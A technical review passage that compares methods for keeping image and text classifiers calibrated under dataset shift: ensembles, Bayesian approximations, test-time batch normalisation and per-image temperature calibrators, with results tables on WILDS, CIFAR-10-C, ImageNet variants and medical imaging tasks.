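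On RxRx1, some of the networks with the best calibration scores were nearly useless. The task has 1,139 classes, and even the plain network was right on only 8.3% of the shifted images. Variational inference got 3.8% and Laplace 1.0%. iVON, another version of variational inference, had an ECE of 0.009 with an accuracy of 0.3%. These models were almost always wrong, but their confidence was also low, as with the invented coin-toss classifier earlier. Among the methods that kept a reasonable accuracy, the plain ensemble was the best calibrated. Dropout and SWAG on their own were worse than the plain network.

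The ranking of methods also changed on PovertyMap. BBB was the second-best calibrated of the five single models in the table, after dropout, but its ensemble was the worst calibrated. This reversal is weak evidence, because the 95% intervals of the ensembles overlap (−0.309 ± 0.027 for BBB and −0.283 ± 0.027 for the plain ensemble). The size of the calibration error is also partly due to the set-up. Every network assumed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the plain network's typical error on the shifted images was about 0.5, so its prediction intervals were far too narrow. SWAG and Laplace added almost no spread to its predictions, and ensembles added some, but not nearly enough.

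### Results on text

On the two text tasks, ensembles brought almost no benefit. The plain ensemble's accuracy and calibration were within about one percentage point of the single network's. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members end up at nearly the same solution because they all start from the same pre-trained network, which leaves little disagreement to average out. But the members of the image ensembles also shared a pre-trained network, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Short training is also unlikely to be the reason, since the CivilComments networks received 84,000 updates, compared with 97,000 for the iWildCam networks. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, and the failure may be specific to that model.

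Variational inference made the text models more accurate but not better calibrated. On Amazon it raised accuracy from 65.5% to 69.5% and more than doubled the overconfidence. SWAG nearly halved the overconfidence on the hardest group of CivilComments, but over all comments it made an almost perfectly calibrated network (−0.012) underconfident by 15 points.

### The same methods on CIFAR-10-C

For the tests on corrupted images, Seligmann and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10. The table gives the signed ECE on clean images and at three corruption strengths.

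| Method | Clean | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | −0.045 | −0.080 | −0.128 | −0.217 |
| Dropout | +0.007 | −0.004 | −0.047 | −0.141 |
| SWAG | +0.042 | +0.047 | +0.031 | −0.012 |
| Laplace | −0.040 | −0.074 | −0.119 | −0.203 |
| Variational (BBB) | −0.046 | −0.083 | −0.154 | −0.268 |
| Ensemble, plain | +0.003 | −0.003 | −0.027 | −0.075 |
| Ensemble, dropout | +0.031 | +0.026 | 0.000 | −0.069 |
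| Ensemble, SWAG | +0.099 | +0.117 | +0.117 | +0.082 |
| Ensemble, Laplace | +0.007 | −0.001 | −0.015 | −0.072 |
| Ensemble, BBB | +0.018 | +0.006 | −0.026 | −0.114 |

The plain ensemble is better calibrated than the plain network under both synthetic corruptions and natural shifts. It cut the signed gap by 65% at corruption strength 5, and by 64% to 89% on the three natural image tasks.

The ensemble and SWAG rank differently on strongly corrupted images than on the natural tasks. At strength 5, a single SWAG network had almost no signed error, while the ensemble was overconfident by 7.5 points. Someone who tested only on strongly corrupted images would choose SWAG, which also needs much less compute. But SWAG's gap was eight times the ensemble's on iWildCam and more than twice as large on FMoW and RxRx1. SWAG's good result at strength 5 is partly a coincidence, because it was underconfident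 on clean images and its accuracy fell faster than its confidence until the two roughly matched. At strengths 1 and 3, the ensemble was better calibrated, as it was on the natural tasks.

SWAG's different behaviour could also come from fine-tuning. Its distribution is only as wide as the range of weights it saves late in training. The CIFAR-10 networks used a learning rate between 0.05 and 0.005 at that stage, and the iWildCam networks used a different optimiser with a rate of 0.00003. Small steps away from a pre-trained network would leave little variation for SWAG to capture. No experiment in the study separates this effect from the effect of the shift.

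BBB's rank changes even more. It was the most overconfident single model at strength 5 and the least overconfident of the five on FMoW. Across the five single models, the rank correlation between the size of the signed error at strength 5 and its size on the natural shift is −0.1 for both iWildCam and FMoW. Without BBB, the correlations rise to 0.4 and 0.8. These numbers are rough with so few methods, but most of the disagreement on these two tasks comes from BBB, the one method that the researchers applied to the whole network on CIFAR-10 and only to the last layer on the fine-tuned tasks. The change of order may therefore be due more to the difference in set-up than to the difference between corruptions and natural shifts.

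As on CIFAR-10-C, the plain network became more overconfident under shift, though only slightly, on every task where the study reports its results on both in-distribution and shifted data. Its signed ECE went from −0.104 to −0.140 on iWildCam, from −0.232 to −0.262 on RxRx1 and from −0.049 to −0.067 on Amazon. These changes are no larger than the change the mildest corruptions caused on CIFAR-10. Most of the overconfidence was there before the shift, so extrapolating from CIFAR-10-C would have overestimated the harm done by new cameras and underestimated the total calibration error.

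The change in confidence also varied by dataset. On iWildCam, the plain network lost 10.5 points of accuracy and 6.9 points of average confidence. On CIFAR-10-C at strength 3, it lost 12 points of accuracy but only 3.7 points of confidence. On RxRx1, however, accuracy fell by two points and confidence did not fall.

For a convolutional image classifier, the plain ensemble is the safest choice among these methods. It beat every non-ensembled Bayesian model on iWildCam and FMoW, and on RxRx1 it lost only to models with much lower accuracy. Using Bayesian models as ensemble members added little. The dropout ensemble was slightly better than the plain one on two of the three tasks and slightly worse on the third. The case for an ensemble is much weaker if the single model is already close to calibrated or is a fine-tuned text transformer.

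### Why an exact Bayesian average can fail on noise

A more exact calculation of the posterior can make a network less accurate on corrupted images, even if rougher approximations help. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the method closest to an exact calculation, draws weight settings from the posterior by simulating long paths through the space of possible weights. It takes so much computation that researchers can use it only on small problems. On images with the strongest pixelation, an HMC network was right on 44% and a plain network on 69%, although the HMC network was about five points more accurate on clean images. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why.

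The simplest example is MNIST, where the corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every training image. A first-layer weight connected to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the training data contain no information about it. Its posterior is the same as its prior, and each draw from the posterior gives it a random value. Ordinary training penalizes large weights, which pushes the unused weight to zero.

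This matters only when noise makes the corner pixels nonzero. Suppose 100 of these pixels take the value 0.5 and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. Each first-layer neuron then receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5, and this input changes with each draw of the weights. The corner pixels don't affect the plain network because its weights on them are zero.

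The same thing happens whenever pixels depend on each other in a fixed linear way. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value a, their joint contribution is a × (w₁ + w₂), so the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. The difference stays random, which does not affect the output as long as the pixels are equal. Noise changes each pixel separately, so the random difference then affects the output. Convolutional networks have this problem within the small patches that their filters process. Shifting an image sideways leaves the patches intact, and HMC networks performed well on shifted images.

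The researchers tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST images along chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation in the training images badly hurt the HMC network but not the plain one. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of most variation. A prior that keeps weights small in the low-variation directions made HMC much more robust, in many cases comparable to a deep ensemble.

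The methods that need less compute avoid most of this damage because they are less exact. A deep ensemble averages plain networks, whose unused weights are all near zero. SWAG uses weights saved late in training, after the penalty has shrunk the unused ones. The usual form of variational inference, including BBB, gives each weight an independent spread. It cannot hold the sum of two weights fixed while their difference varies freely, so it must keep both spreads narrow. On MNIST with Gaussian noise, a fully connected network had 70.6% accuracy with plain training, 62.5% with variational inference and 43.2% with HMC.

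Results were mixed on shifts closer to natural ones. Izmailov and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, a different collection of photographs that shares nine of the ten classes. HMC did better there than the plain network but worse than an ensemble of ten, whereas it did worse than the plain network on most CIFAR-10-C corruptions. STL-10 may have done less harm than noise because neighbouring pixels in a new photograph are still similar. But when they trained convolutional networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers, HMC was almost 20 points less accurate than the plain network. House numbers rarely have a uniformly black background, so this shift also breaks the regularities of MNIST.

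These figures are all accuracies, and the effect on calibration was milder. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC had a better average ECE than the plain network but a much worse one than the ensemble at high strengths. HMC did better in the tables of Seligmann and colleagues, which include its results for a larger network. At strength 5 its signed ECE was −0.054, against −0.075 for the ensemble, but it classified only 59% of the images correctly, against 73%. They note that other researchers have criticised these HMC samples because separate runs gave different predictions.

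### An ensemble or one larger network

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many parameters as one member, so a fair comparison is with a single larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether disagreement between members adds anything that such a network lacks.

They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. With this definition, an ensemble's uncertainty is the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between them. For example, two members with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) have uncertainties of 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble's probabilities are (0.7, 0.3), with an uncertainty of 0.42, and the difference of 0.08 is the variance. The ensemble's Brier score is also better than the members' average by 0.08.

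The usual explanation for the success of ensembles is that their members disagree more on shifted images. Abe and colleagues found this greater disagreement in ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. But when they compared clean and shifted images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, the disagreement was almost the same. Members disagreed more on shifted images only because each member was more uncertain there.

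They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. The two had the same Brier score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs gathered in the same way as CIFAR-10. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their per-image improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

The researchers plotted calibration error on in-distribution images against calibration error on shifted images for many single networks and ensembles. ECE on the two kinds of images was barely correlated, so they used a version based on squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. They tested two mild natural shifts, ImageNet-V2 and CINIC-10, which has the CIFAR-10 classes but pictures from ImageNet. On both, ensembles were no better calibrated than single networks with a similar in-distribution calibration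 error.

Abe and colleagues compare ensembles with single networks that already match them on in-distribution data. Such networks can be hard to find, so the result does not mean that any larger network can replace an ensemble. In the 2019 comparison, widening the networks did not help on the stronger corruptions. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that calibration under shift tends to get worse as models grow. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable, though computationally demanding, way to improve a network.

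Later work has added to the evidence for ensembles without settling this question. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.323 for one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C at strength 5 and 0.206 for a deep ensemble, but it uses the same architecture for every method and doesn't test a larger network. It also reports that BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights to save resources, behaves more like a single model than like an ensemble.

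*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models pre-trained on satellite images by corrupting the inputs with cloud. Ensembles of small classifiers on top of these models helped somewhat but left large errors. A Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples, roughly halved the signed ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. Seligmann and colleagues had tried a related method, SNGP, on natural shifts with less success. On FMoW, which also consists of satellite images, SNGP halved the plain network's signed ECE, but accuracy fell from 52% to 41%. On iWildCam, it was more overconfident than the plain network.

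## Batch normalisation computed at test time

Ensembles and Bayesian methods lower a network's confidence by averaging several predictions. Another approach is to adjust how a single network processes changed images. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals using averages stored during training. These averages may no longer fit when the images change. Nado, Padhy and colleagues tested recomputing them from the test images, which requires no labels or retraining (*Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, 2020).

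### What the layer does

A convolutional network processes an image through many channels. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge or a colour, and produces a value at every position in the image. Batch normalisation subtracts the channel's mean from these values and divides by their spread:

normalised x = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here x is the channel's value at one position in one image, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the network computes μ and σ² over all images and positions in the current batch, and also keeps a running average of both. At test time it normally uses the running averages, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on the others. Nado and colleagues instead computed μ and σ² from each test batch, without changing the network's weights.

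Suppose a channel measures the strength of edges, and its values on the training images have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A strong edge with the value 4 becomes (4 − 2) / 1 = 2 after normalisation. The mildest contrast corruption in ImageNet-C keeps 40% of the contrast, so the mean falls to 0.8, the standard deviation to 0.4 and the strong edge's value to 1.6. Normalising with the stored training mean and standard deviation gives (1.6 − 2) / 1 = −0.4, the value of an edge slightly weaker than average. Using the mean and standard deviation of the low-contrast batch instead gives (1.6 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 2, the same as for the original image.

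Nado and colleagues compare the division by the spread to a temperature that the network sets again for every batch, without labels.

### Results on corrupted images

Nado and colleagues used 19 corruption types at five strengths. Their ResNet-50 reached a mean corruption error of 60.28% on ImageNet-C. This metric, from Hendrycks and Dietterich, adjusts error rates relative to AlexNet's and averages them over the corruption types, so lower is better. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues independently tested the same idea in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020). They reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 62.2% and raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 standard networks they tried improved, typically by about ten points of mean corruption error.

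Nado and colleagues plotted calibration at each corruption strength. On CIFAR-10-C, the Brier score of an ensemble of ten networks with new normalisation averages barely changed as the corruptions got stronger. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, reported results for single networks, averaged on the corruption suites over all types and strengths. They computed the new normalisation averages from all the unlabelled images in each test set. TinyImageNet-C is a corrupted version of a smaller relative of ImageNet, and Stylized ImageNet contains ImageNet pictures with altered texture and style.

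| Test set | Accuracy, stored averages | Accuracy, new averages | ECE, stored averages | ECE, new averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3% | 83.6% | 0.215 | 0.113 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7% | 40.1% | 0.250 | 0.152 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% | 0.120 | 0.052 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.2% | 0.309 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2% | 60.9% | 0.106 | 0.103 |

On the four synthetic sets, the new averages cut ECE by 39% to 58% and raised accuracy. Part of the calibration gain comes from the higher accuracy. On ImageNet-C, Nado and colleagues also found that with the new averages, confidence was slightly lower and predictions at a given confidence were more often right.

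The ensemble on ImageNet-C is an exception. With new averages, it had the best accuracy and Brier score of all the methods but a worse ECE than with stored ones. Nado and colleagues suspect that the worse ECE is an artefact of the number of bins. It could also reflect real underconfidence, since the new averages had already made the members less confident. The better Brier score does not rule this out, because the rise in accuracy could explain it.

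### Results on new photographs

Nado and colleagues tested two natural sets, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. The table shows results with stored averages before each arrow and with new averages after it. The Brier scores are the published values multiplied by 1,000, the number of classes, to match the definition given earlier.

| Test set | Method | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
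| ImageNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | 62.0% → 58.3% | 0.514 → 0.547 | 0.085 → 0.065 |
| ImageNet-V2 | ResNet-50 with temperature scaling | 62.0% → 58.3% | 0.513 → 0.546 | 0.080 → 0.060 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Ensemble of ten | 65.5% → 62.1% | 0.464 → 0.502 | 0.020 → 0.026 |
| ImageNet-A | DenseNet-121 | 1.80% → 1.87% | 1.252 → 1.148 | 0.407 → 0.290 |

On ImageNet-V2, the single network's ECE improved, but its accuracy and Brier score got worse. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell by about six points while its accuracy fell by about four. Nado and colleagues saw the same pattern on ordinary ImageNet test images, so the shift probably did not cause the lower ECE. The ensemble got worse on all three measures.

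Burns and Steinhardt found that using averages computed from the test images barely improved ECE on ImageNet-V2 and lowered accuracy. They can explain much of the lost accuracy by a difference in cropping. Networks are trained on randomly cropped images but not tested on them, so the new averages differ from the stored ones even if the photographs are of the same kind. When they computed the new averages on randomly cropped test images, accuracy rose to 63.8%, slightly above the 63.2% for stored averages, but ECE was 0.109, slightly worse than the original 0.106.

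The improvement on ImageNet-A is also weak evidence of better calibration. ECE on this set mostly reflects average confidence, which fell from about 42% to 31%. Any method that lowers confidence on all images would improve the score.

Schneider and colleagues measured only accuracy, but on a larger number of natural test sets. They found no gain on ImageNet-V2, and the error on ImageNet-A stayed above 99%. On ObjectNet, recomputing the batch statistics at test time reduced the error from 78.2% to 76.0%, while a network with group normalisation, which does not use batch statistics, reached 70.8%. The largest gain was on ImageNet-R, where the error fell from 63.8% to 59.9%, about a third of the 11.5-point gain on ImageNet-C.

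The method also failed with some pre-trained models, even on corruptions. Nado and colleagues tried it on Noisy Student, an EfficientNet trained with 300 million additional images, and both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet-C got worse. Schneider and colleagues found that new averages reduced the mean corruption error of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6% to 56.7%. The error barely changed for the same network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images (51.7% to 51.6%), and it rose from 45.7% to 47.3% for a larger pre-trained version. Nado and colleagues suggest that such large collections already contain many images that resemble the corrupted ones, so the stored averages are more useful than averages from a small test batch.

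### Which shifts the new averages can undo

Burns and Steinhardt showed that the correction completely undoes a shift if the shift turns every value x of a channel into a × x + b, with the same a and b for every image and every position. In the contrast example, a is 0.4 and b is 0. Many corruptions come close to meeting this condition, because one formula at one strength alters every image in much the same way. Blur, for instance, weakens the response to edges everywhere, and dividing by the smaller spread amplifies what remains.

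A new viewpoint or an unusual background does not change a channel in this uniform way. One photograph of a chair from above may activate the channel more and the next photograph less, so the batch averages hardly move, or move for reasons unrelated to most of the images. Schneider and colleagues give this explanation for ObjectNet. To test it, they shuffled the corruption types and strengths of ImageNet-C, and the error was then almost the same with new averages (60.9%) as with stored ones (61.1%). But Nado and colleagues found that calibration was still better with new averages when they mixed up to 19 corruption types.

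A synthetic change can also break the condition. Burns and Steinhardt kept the central quarter of each image's area and replaced the rest with black pixels. The black border changes the averages, so the correction wrongly rescales the centre, where the object is. Using the new averages lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet.

An uneven mix of classes causes a similar error without any change in the images. In an example from Burns and Steinhardt, a feature averages −2 for one class and +2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier separates them at zero. If the classes are equally common, the overall mean is zero and the classifier gets about 98% right. If seven-eighths of the test images belong to the class at −2, the overall mean becomes −1.5. Test-time normalisation shifts that mean to zero, which moves the larger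 class to −0.5 and puts about 31% of its images on the wrong side. With the stored averages, accuracy would have stayed at about 98%.

Burns and Steinhardt tested on subsets of the ten classes in CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy with the new averages fell below 50% when only one class was left, but it stayed high if they updated only the first 21 of the 37 normalisation layers. Early layers respond mostly to edges and colours, which all classes share, so their averages depend less on the class mix. This matters for any clinic where most patients are healthy, because almost every batch will have an uneven class mix.

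Small batches are a problem because a mean over a few images is a poor estimate. Schneider and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 needed about eight images before the new averages beat the stored ones on ImageNet-C, and that most of the gain came with 16 to 32. Nado and colleagues got good results with 100. For smaller batches, Schneider and colleagues blend the two:

μ = N/(N + n) × stored μ + n/(N + n) × batch μ

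The method averages the stored mean, with weight N, and the test batch's mean, with weight n, the number of test images. It blends the variance in the same way. With N = 16 and eight low-contrast images, the stored mean of 2 gets two-thirds of the weight and the batch mean of 0.8 gets one-third, so the blended mean is 1.6. The strong edge in the earlier example then becomes 0, compared with −0.4 for no correction and 2 for a full one. With N = 16, even a single test image reduced the mean corruption error from 76.7% to 71.4%. On natural sets, the method helped only with larger batches, of more than 32 images for ImageNet-R and more than 128 for a slight gain on ObjectNet.

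The network can classify one batch using averages computed from another. Nado and colleagues computed the averages from the first 500 images of each corrupted set and reused them for the rest, with only a marginal loss in performance. A clinic could therefore compute the averages once, after installing a new scanner, but an unusual mix of patients that day would affect every later prediction.

### Tissue slides from a new hospital

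Camelyon17 is a natural shift that comes close to meeting Burns and Steinhardt's condition. The task is to decide whether a small image of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes the WILDS version, which has 302,436 training images from three hospitals and 85,054 test images from another. According to *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), the test hospital's images looked the most distinctive. Much of the difference between hospitals is in how they stain the tissue, which changes the colours of a whole slide in roughly the same way.

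Seligmann and colleagues found that networks using batch averages were as accurate on the new hospital as on the training hospitals. They were also better calibrated than networks using stored averages, and their results varied much less between training runs. Seligmann and colleagues therefore attribute much of the accuracy lost with stored averages to batch normalisation rather than to the new data.

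That conclusion may go too far, because a network without batch normalisation also does poorly on the new hospital. *Counterbalancing Teacher* (2022) reports 70.3% accuracy (± 6.4) for a DenseNet-121 with batch normalisation and stored averages, and 72.0% (± 0.9) for the same network without it. Removing the layers made the results more consistent but hardly more accurate. Similarly, Schneider and colleagues found that networks without batch normalisation did slightly better on ImageNet-C than networks with stored averages, but much worse than networks with averages recomputed at test time. In their view, the shift affects both kinds of network, but batch normalisation makes it easy to correct.

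The Camelyon17 test also suits the method unusually well because the training and test sets each contain half tumour and half normal images, so the class mix does not distort the averages. Images from an actual slide would rarely be so balanced. Chattopadhyay et al. (2022), in *FUSION*, proposed blending stored and new averages to handle differences in staining, with a weight that sets how far the correction goes.

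In Seligmann and colleagues' other WILDS results, plain networks became only slightly more overconfident on new wildlife cameras and new batches of cell images. These networks were also normalising with the test images, because the researchers never used stored averages in their normalisation layers. The shift might have had a larger effect in the usual set-up with stored averages.

### Methods that keep training on the test images

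Recomputing averages is the simplest form of test-time adaptation, in which a network adjusts itself to unlabelled test images. Other methods also change some weights. The well-known method TENT uses the averages of the test batch, then tunes a scale and an offset in each normalisation layer so that the predicted probabilities concentrate on fewer classes. This raises confidence whether or not the prediction is right, so calibration may worsen even while accuracy improves.

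*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that on ImageNet-C, ECE tended to rise as adapted models became more accurate than the original one. Its method preserves the ranking among predictions during adaptation, and it kept both ECE and error low. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) examined TENT on all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and computed ECE separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Both rose steadily with corruption strength. ECE is one minus the average confidence for correct predictions and the average confidence for incorrect ones, so confidence fell on the correct predictions and rose on the incorrect ones. This makes confidence less useful for deciding which images to refer to a person.

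Corruptions remain a common test for these methods. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) measures ECE at strength 5 on ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. It also trains a small add-on network on the 15 standard corruption types, then tests accuracy on the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning. Good results there would show that the method handles new corruptions, but would provide little evidence about how it handles new photographs.

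*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) uses natural shifts. Prompt tuning applies to models that compare an image with a text description of each class, and it adjusts the description at test time instead of the normalisation layers. The proposed objective gave an average ECE of 0.036 on a group of sets that included ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, lower than that of earlier prompt-tuning methods. On a separate group of specialised image collections, the existing method DynaPrompt had an average ECE of 0.136, which the new objective reduced to 0.040 while raising accuracy from 64.2% to 65.5%. DynaPrompt's ECE on the individual collections ranged from 0.03 to 0.34, so an average over several natural sets does not reliably indicate the error on any one of them.

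## Recalibration methods developed on corruptions, tested on eight natural shifts

Post-hoc calibrators change only a network's output probabilities, whereas recomputing normalisation averages changes how the network processes an image. Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every image, and in the 2019 benchmark its benefit shrank as corruptions got stronger. Researchers have since built calibrators that choose a temperature for each image, so that an unfamiliar image gets a higher temperature and therefore lower confidence. They ranked these methods mostly on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and a later comparison on eight natural shifts tests whether the ranking holds.

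### A temperature for each image

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, proposed density-aware calibration. They assume that a network is less reliable on images that are unlike its training images. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its feature vector. For a new image, the method compares this vector with those of the training images and records the distance s to the k-th nearest one, for example the 50th nearest for CIFAR-10. It does this at several layers and combines the distances into a temperature:

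S(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_L s_L

The method fits the weights w on clean validation images by minimising the squared difference between the probabilities and the true labels. The weights on the distances cannot be negative, because a negative weight would raise confidence on outliers. If only one layer has a nonzero weight, equal to 3, and w₀ is 0.5, a typical image at distance 0.3 gets a temperature of 1.4, and an outlier at distance 0.7 gets 2.6. With raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 for both, confidence is 0.77 for the typical image and 0.60 for the outlier. The rescaled scores then go to a second calibrator, such as ordinary temperature scaling.

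Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use only the raw scores f₁, …, f_K of the K classes. They compute a quantity called the energy:

F(x) = −log (exp f₁(x) + … + exp f_K(x))

The energy contains information that softmax discards. The scores 4, 2, 0 and the scores 10, 8, 6 give the same probabilities, but their energies are −4.14 and −10.14. Kim and Kwon found that energies tend to be lower for correct predictions than for wrong ones, and lower for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. They therefore fit one bell curve to the energies of correct predictions and another to those of wrong predictions, and set the temperature as

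T(x) = T₀ − θ₁ × P_correct(F(x)) + θ₂ × P_wrong(F(x))

T₀ is the ordinary temperature fitted on clean images, and P_correct and P_wrong are the heights of the two curves at the image's energy. An energy typical of wrong predictions raises the temperature. An image whose energy is far from both curves gets T₀, because both heights are close to zero.

To fit the curves and the two parameters θ, Kim and Kwon added images unrelated to the task and counted every prediction on them as wrong. For CIFAR-10, they added 100 photographs of house numbers to 5,000 clean validation images. For ImageNet, they added 3,500 photographs of textures to 12,500 clean validation images.

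### The results on corrupted images

Tomani and colleagues averaged ECE over 18 corruption types and six strengths, where strength 0 means clean images. The table shows some of their networks.

| Network and dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Density-aware, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.193 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.344 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
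| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| DenseNet-169, ImageNet | 0.133 | 0.066 | 0.048 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.038 |

Density-aware calibration reduced the error left after temperature scaling on all 12 networks tested, though by very different amounts. The transformer ViT-B was already well calibrated. Temperature scaling made it worse, and the density-aware step only restored its original calibration. With one other calibrator, the step raised ECE on a CIFAR-100 network from 0.110 to 0.150. Brier scores changed less than ECE did, with DenseNet-169 going from 0.651 to 0.646.

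The only natural images in this study came from the 200 ObjectNet classes that are not in ImageNet. Like the unknown classes in the 2019 benchmark, they cannot be used to test whether a method stays calibrated on familiar objects.

Kim and Kwon used 19 corruption types at the same six strengths, and also tested on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. The table gives the ECE of their DenseNet-201 networks.

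| Test images | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Energy-based, no unrelated images | Energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean and corrupted | 0.129 | 0.093 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| ImageNet, clean and corrupted | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.268 | 0.244 | not reported | 0.152 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.362 | 0.338 | not reported | 0.248 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.256 | not reported | 0.171 |

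Without the unrelated images, the energy-based method had a much lower ECE than temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 but the same ECE on ImageNet. Its whole gain on ImageNet therefore came from adding the texture photographs.

On corruptions, the energy-based method also did slightly better than the density-aware one. Kim and Kwon's energy-based method had an ECE of 0.050 on ImageNet-C, against 0.051 for the best density-aware combination they tested, and the gap was wider on CIFAR-10-C (0.060 against 0.085). Combining the two methods improved calibration on CIFAR-100-C but worsened it on the other two suites.

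The energy-based method had 27% to 37% lower ECE than temperature scaling on the three natural sets, and 10% lower on ImageNet's corruptions. Its larger advantage on the natural sets may be because temperature scaling had no access to the texture photographs. ImageNet-A also favours any method that lowers confidence.

### Eight tasks and 420 networks

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues removed this advantage by giving every calibrator the same unrelated images. They tested eight classification tasks, four of them medical.

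| Task | Classes | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | Groups of animals, e.g. black bears and sloth bears | Other members of the same groups, e.g. brown bears and polar bears |
| Entity30 | 30 | Categories built in the same way | Other members of the same categories |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches |
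| iWildCam | 182 | Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new locations |
| Camelyon17 | 2 | Tissue slides from three hospitals | Slides from two other hospitals |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | The CheXpert collection | The MIMIC-CXR collection, with other scanners and patients |
| Retinal photographs | 5 | A collection from the United States | Collections from France and India |
| Breast density | 4 | Mammograms from one scanner model | Five other models, and another image type from the same model |

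In chest X-rays, retinal photographs, iWildCam and DomainNet, the class frequencies change along with the images. Corruption suites never change them.

For each task, the researchers trained six network architectures from scratch with five training losses, for a total of 240 networks across all tasks. The other 180 networks started from foundation models, which are pre-trained on very large collections of images. They used four foundation models for every task and a fifth for the medical tasks.

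The researchers compared ten post-hoc methods, including variants with and without unrelated images. Besides temperature scaling and the energy-based method, these included isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy. They also included IROVaTS, which combines isotonic regression for each class with a form of temperature scaling. IROVaTS can change the predicted class, and it tended to lower accuracy. The unrelated images were always photographs of textures, roughly one for every ten clean images in the fitting set. For temperature scaling and isotonic regression, the researchers labelled each texture photograph as equally likely to belong to every class.

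### The unrelated images mattered more than the calibrator

On all eight tasks, the calibrators fitted with texture photographs did best on shifted images, by both ECE and Brier score. Plain temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent and at least as good as the energy-based method. The result held whether or not the textures resembled the task's images, and it also held for networks that started from foundation models.

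They checked the ranking with two statistical tests. The Friedman test, which ranks every combination of training loss and calibrator separately for each pair of task and architecture, showed that the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. They then used the Nemenyi test to find which combinations differed. Calibrators with access to texture images differed significantly from those without, but there was no significant difference between calibrators with the same access.

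The calibrators may differ in quality, because the Nemenyi test corrects for comparing many pairs and so can miss small differences. The significant result also rests on less data than it seems to, because the 48 pairs of task and architecture cover only eight tasks. Still, the energy-based method has no demonstrated advantage over a simpler calibrator fitted on the same data.

Part of this change in ranking is due to a fairer comparison rather than to natural images. Kim and Kwon never fitted temperature scaling with unrelated images; had they done so, the two methods might also have tied on corruptions. When neither method used unrelated images, the energy-based method had a 42% lower ECE than temperature scaling on CIFAR-10's corruptions, but no advantage on ImageNet's corruptions and no significant advantage on the eight natural shifts.

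Density-aware calibration also gave mixed results on the natural shifts, although its results on corruptions suggested it would help almost everywhere. It brought substantial gains on the mammograms, had little effect on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays, and made the energy-based method and IROVaTS worse on Camelyon17.

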